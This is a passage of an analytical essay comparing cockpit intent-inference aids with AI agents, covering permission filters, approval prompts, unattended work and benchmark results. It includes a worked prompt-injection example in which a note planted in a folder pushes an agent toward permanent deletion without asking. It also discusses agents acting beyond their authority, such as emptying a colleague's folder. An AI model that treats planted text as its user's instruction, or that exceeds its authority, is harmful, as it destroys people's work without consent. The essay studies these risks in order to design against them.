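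A strict filter makes more sense for a narrow class of dangerous actions. Suppose one in 20 permanent deletions is overeager, and the filter's error rates stay the same. For each additional overeager deletion it stopped, the filter would mistakenly block only about 15 others. An agent could use the strict filter for deletions and the more permissive check for everything else, much as a pilot could set different levels for different tasks.

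Anthropic's design already combines the two approaches. It has more than 20 default rules about what to block, a short list of exceptions, and a model that decides how these apply and what the user has authorised. When a user turns on the automated mode, Claude Code also drops any rules she has written that would let almost any command run, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise run without review. It keeps narrow permissions, such as one for running tools that tidy the layout of code. Permission to run anything is technically pre-authorisation, but the user hasn't considered what she is permitting in the way a crew does when it decides who may send a spot report.

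The chaff contract suggests another kind of rule, based on facts the agent can check. The woman might let the agent delete files without asking if she created them and they were backed up in the past day, and have it archive everything else. The agent could apply this rule without deciding what she meant by "clear out". But she would have to think of the rule before she needed it, and it wouldn't help with other requests, such as canceling a job.

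## Where does the comparison between cockpits and AI agents break down?

In most respects, intent was easier to infer in a cockpit than in an office. A rule written in advance, like the contract for releasing chaff, works best when its author can foresee the situations it will cover, as cockpit designers usually could. Pilots were also highly trained, saw the results as they appeared, and in the main test could correct a wrong display with a button press.

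An aid that did well in a cockpit may do worse without the cockpit's advantages, such as trained users. But if trained pilots struggled with something, untrained users will probably struggle at least as much. The failures of the cockpit programmes are therefore better evidence about AI agents than their successes. The main exceptions are failures that arose because pilots had less time than most users of agents or fewer ways to explain themselves.

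### Scripted tasks and open-ended requests

Miller drew a similar contrast in 1999. Other intelligent interfaces of the period had to handle vast amounts of information and unstructured tasks, such as a university student's web search, but under fairly mild time limits. Helicopter crews had less information to handle because it came from known sensors and pre-formatted messages. They also shared scripts for most of their tasks and usually had a doctrine to fall back on when something unexpected happened.

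The woman who wants her old project folder cleared out has no such doctrine, so the pilots' tolerance of occasional wrong inferences is weak evidence that she would tolerate them too. Even when the helicopter's software was wrong, it picked a task that the crew knew and could plausibly have been doing, whereas an agent can make a mistake its user would never have thought to guard against.

Pre-authorisation can still work despite this difference, because a designer can list many of the actions an agent can take, such as deleting files, sending messages and making payments, even if nobody can list every request a person might make. The woman could insist on approving every permanent deletion, whatever its purpose. Such a rule is harder to apply if the agent can type commands into a computer, because a single command can do almost anything.

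### Users without training

The pilots in the 1998 simulation had nearly 25 hours of training and found their displays "almost always" predictable. Most people start using an AI agent with no training, so they probably won't find it as predictable. They will learn from experience, but developers replace the models behind agents every few months, and some of what users have learned may then no longer be true.

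Airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's study approved faulty proposals despite their training. Ordinary users lack that training, which strengthens the case against relying on approval prompts.

Miller and Dorneich report that even a short time with a working system often changed users' ideas about how they wanted to interact with an associate. This is a reason not to make new users choose all of an agent's permissions on the first day. A designer could start with narrow permissions and invite users to change them once they have seen what the agent does.

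### Work that nobody watches

A pilot sees a wrong display page within seconds, whereas an agent may work for hours while its user is asleep. Suppose a long job requires 50 decisions about what the user meant, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Because the user is asleep, she can't correct a mistake before the agent builds on it, and in the morning she will find both the mistake and everything that followed from it.

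This weakens the argument for displaying the inferred goal and carrying on, because she can't correct the goal while she is away. Backups and limits that she sets beforehand become more important.

The woman can answer a question in ten seconds while she is at her desk, but once she has gone home, the same question may hold up the work all night. The agent should therefore try to find the ambiguities before she leaves. If it finds another later, it can set that part of the job aside and work on whatever doesn't depend on the answer.

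### From changing displays to taking action

The 1998 simulation tested changes to displays, so it gives little guidance about software that acts. *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an associate that can also act, built for helicopter crews who direct unmanned aircraft as well as fly. If a pilot neglects an important task, the associate first draws attention to it. If the pilot already has too much to do, the associate simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution that takes one button press. It takes over a task only when the crew can't manage it and the risk is high.

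In one simulated flight, a pilot was taking off from a landing zone as enemy troops approached. He had not finished the after-takeoff checklist, which would have switched on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate detected that he was busy with two demanding tasks, so it ran the checklist itself. He later rated it 6 out of 7 for making him feel supported.

Brand and Schulte examined 45 interventions, and pilots found 87% of them useful. Pilots judged the type of intervention appropriate in 93% of cases but clearly understood the intervention in only 78%, so at least seven interventions were appropriate but not clear to the pilot. This is some of the best evidence that appropriate help can still confuse the person receiving it. But the developers evaluated their own system in a simulator with few pilots, and they did not compare it with flights without the associate.

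According to Brand and Schulte, the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, in some cases by lowering the landing gear just before touchdown. A crew about to touch down clearly wants the landing gear lowered. Office work has few emergencies in which the right action is so obvious, so the rule about taking over permits an agent to step in much less often than a cockpit associate.

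Even this associate acted only within the crew's mission. An agent that clears out a shared folder can harm a colleague who never agreed to use the agent. Limits on authority therefore matter more for agents than for a system that rearranges a pilot's screens. Unfortunately, the cockpit research offers the least evidence on these limits. The British team worked through its contracts for disoriented pilots on a storyboard, and the Americans left the division of tasks out of their simulation.

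### Conversation, and text from strangers

The planners of the Pilot's Associate wanted pilots to talk to it. According to Good Science Project, cockpit noise limited pilots to about fifty commands, while a naval system from the same DARPA initiative had a vocabulary of nearly 5,000 words. Pilots therefore communicated with the aids mainly through the controls, and the aids had to infer most of what pilots left unsaid. An AI agent can ask the user or state its interpretation in a sentence, so it has less reason to infer a goal silently.

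Most agents also wait for a request, whereas the cockpit aids acted without one. Ferreira calls current agents mostly reactive because an outside trigger, such as an instruction or a schedule, starts them. He imagines a personal assistant that must decide which of three things, detected almost at once, justifies an interruption: a critical warning from a system at the user's work, family messages about a school event, or signs that the user has not moved for hours. The helicopter's unrequested display changes are a closer precedent for that assistant than for an agent clearing out a folder.

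Because agents work with language, they can also mistake a stranger's words for the user's instructions, a problem the cockpit aids hardly had. An enemy might deceive the helicopter's sensors, but only the crew could move its controls, so a turn was always evidence about what the crew was doing. An agent receives the user's instructions as text, in the same form as the emails, web pages and files it reads that strangers have written.

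Suppose the project folder contains an old note saying, "Delete everything here when the project ends." Before reading it, the agent puts the odds that the woman wants deletion at 4 to 1, or 80%. If it treats the note as her own words, and such words are ten times as likely from someone who wants deletion as from someone who doesn't, the odds rise to 40 to 1, or about 97.6%. That is just above the 97.5% threshold for deleting the files permanently without asking.

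The cockpit record offers little help with this, and a better starting point is OpenAI's ranking of instructions by source.

### Why did so few associate systems enter service?

The record may be unreliable, because developers wrote much of it and few of their systems entered service. The histories have a related problem. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history of the initiative that funded the Pilot's Associate. Roland recalls that the initiative's veterans wanted the book to capture their achievements and leave out people and politics. As far as he could tell, they never lied, but they did not tell all they knew. DARPA withdrew its support before the book was finished, after a new office director worried that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one. Good Science Project relies partly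 on this book, so its account isn't fully independent of the participants.

Developers have more reason to exaggerate success than to invent failure, so their admission that the Pilot's Associate was somewhat too autonomous is more credible than the high ratings in their own tests.

The reasons for the lack of adoption are mixed. In the Pilot's Associate, according to Good Science Project, each expert system pursued its own objective, and the pilot sometimes received conflicting advice. Lockheed's team responded with a "plan and goal graph", meant to infer what the pilot wanted so that the advice would fit together. Intent inference was thus part of the attempted solution, but it was probably also an obstacle to adoption, since Banks and Lizza listed modelling the pilot and reasoning under uncertainty among the areas needing more research. They also lacked good ways to verify that such a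 system would work correctly.

According to Good Science Project, the Navy began testing its first expert system at Pearl Harbor in 1986, using the same live data as the headquarters. By 1987, work that had taken fifteen hours could take as little as 90 minutes, and the software soon went into operation, helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. Expert systems could evidently enter service in the 1980s when their users were planning staff who didn't need answers within seconds. But the naval project differed from the Pilot's Associate in too many ways for the comparison to show how much intent inference held that project back.

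Brand and Schulte explain that putting their associate into a real aircraft would take a great deal of time and money, or might be impossible for certification reasons. Even if the associate inferred pilots' intent accurately, a regulator would still want to know what it might do in situations nobody had tested.

The claimed transfer to the F-22 is plausible but unproven. Lockheed led both the F-22 and one of the two Pilot's Associate teams. According to Good Science Project, the contractors were willing to share the development costs because they hoped for an advantage in bidding for the fighter. That makes some reuse likely, but it also gave companies a reason to advertise a connection. The "associate systems technologies" that Miller and Dorneich mention could also be planning or assessment software that doesn't infer intent.

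It is also unclear what happened to the Army's work. Miller and Dorneich list several successors to the helicopter programme, including a Warfighter's Associate, a Mobile Commander's Associate and parts of the interface for Future Combat Systems, a huge modernisation programme that the Pentagon cancelled in 2009. They don't mention the earlier plan to install the associate on 218 Apaches from 2007, although they were writing only a year before then. The plan may have lapsed, but the omission doesn't prove that it did or explain why.

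### Do better models make the old record obsolete?

Even a complete and honest record would describe software that is decades old. When the developers of the helicopter associate tested it, they had intent estimation working for one task. A language model can interpret a request nobody anticipated, take account of the conversation around it and suggest meanings no engineer wrote down. This is a serious objection to applying the cockpit lessons to agents, and it rules some of them out. Designers of agents have little reason to copy the templates, or to assume that a system can recognise only goals described in advance.

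It is less clear how accurately current models infer goals that users haven't stated. The closest evidence probably comes from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose system satisfied fewer than 60% of users' hidden preferences in a household simulation, even though it could ask questions. That figure isn't comparable with the pilots' ratings, so it can't be used to measure how far inference has improved since 1998.

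Models also make mistakes when someone has told them the task. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft. In each emergency, the pilot gives an instruction and keeps flying while the model reads the instruments and operates the aircraft's systems. The best performer, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed the whole procedure without breaking a safety rule in 72.6% of attempts, but succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4% of the tasks.

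In two thirds of all the models' failures, the model achieved the essential outcome but missed something else that the procedure required. In other cases, a model erred because it relied on its general knowledge. While restoring power after an electrical fire, one model left the standby battery off because it reasoned that this was part of the fire procedure, which conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. The models would probably have scored higher if Yuan and colleagues had given them the emergency procedures.

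Several models gave the same plausible but wrong reasons, mostly in four of the 12 types of emergency. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 40% of the tasks from those four types, compared with 80% of a set of tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard. Across all 12 models, each 10-point increase in overall success came with an increase of about 4 points on those tasks and about 12 points on the rest. General improvements may therefore help less where local rules differ from common practice, and the woman's team may have such a rule for old projects. But Yuan and colleagues chose these tasks after seeing which mistakes the models shared, which may exaggerate the difference.

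Better inference may also lead people to take bigger risks. In the folder example, there is a 20% chance of a wrong deletion that loses 40, so the expected loss is 8. A better model might reduce the chance to 2% and the expected loss to 0.8. If the woman then trusts it with jobs where a mistake would lose 400, the expected loss is back to 8. Lessons about handling errors become less important only if the chance of a mistake falls faster than the loss from one grows.

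Other lessons would hold even without errors. However well an agent understood the woman, it would still need her colleague's permission to empty his folder, and she would still need the authority to stop it. Pilots found some interventions appropriate but unclear, which suggests that the agent's correct actions could also surprise her.

Interpreting intent isn't fully separate from consent and predictability. Deciding whether "clean up the PR" gives permission to overwrite shared history requires interpretation, so a better model should make fewer mistakes about consent. People may also find an agent more predictable if it nearly always does what they want.

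### Language models in the cockpit

Several groups have now put language models into cockpits. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo. The assistant stays in the background until a warning appears or the pilot asks something, then gives advice based on live flight data and the aircraft's manuals. Three professional pilots tried it in two simulated emergencies. They particularly valued its comparison of nearby airports, and all three wanted to speak to it instead of typing. So the effort of communicating with an assistant still matters in an emergency, even though it can now hold a conversation.

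*AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) is more like the old associates because it adapts what the pilot sees and hears. It uses a language model to adjust visual, sound and text cues to the pilot's mental load during preflight checks in virtual reality. Pilots finished sooner with it than with a paper checklist or with cues that changed at random. The comparison with random changes suggests that the adaptation helped, not merely the extra cues. The researchers describe the results as indicative because they tested only a small group of pilots. The system also responds to the pilot's mental load, not to what the pilot is trying to do.

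A military system may soon provide more evidence. Forecast International's *AUSA 2025 and AI Piloting* (2025) compares the Pilot's Associate with AlphaMosaic, battle management software from the defence company Leidos in which several AI agents coordinate with one another. Leidos has demonstrated it on the F-15EX fighter, and the US Air Force is testing it and aims to field it in 2027. Its technical details aren't public, so it is unclear whether it infers what a pilot intends. Forecast International expects the new systems to succeed where the Pilot's Associate failed if their makers keep them to clearly specified and validated roles.

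None of this work shows how well a language model can infer a pilot's unstated goal and act on it. A more direct test would repeat the 1998 simulation with a language model in place of the intent estimator. In some flights, an experimenter who knew the crew's plans could secretly supply the correct goal instead. If pilots still found the display changes disruptive in those flights, better inference would not solve the problem.
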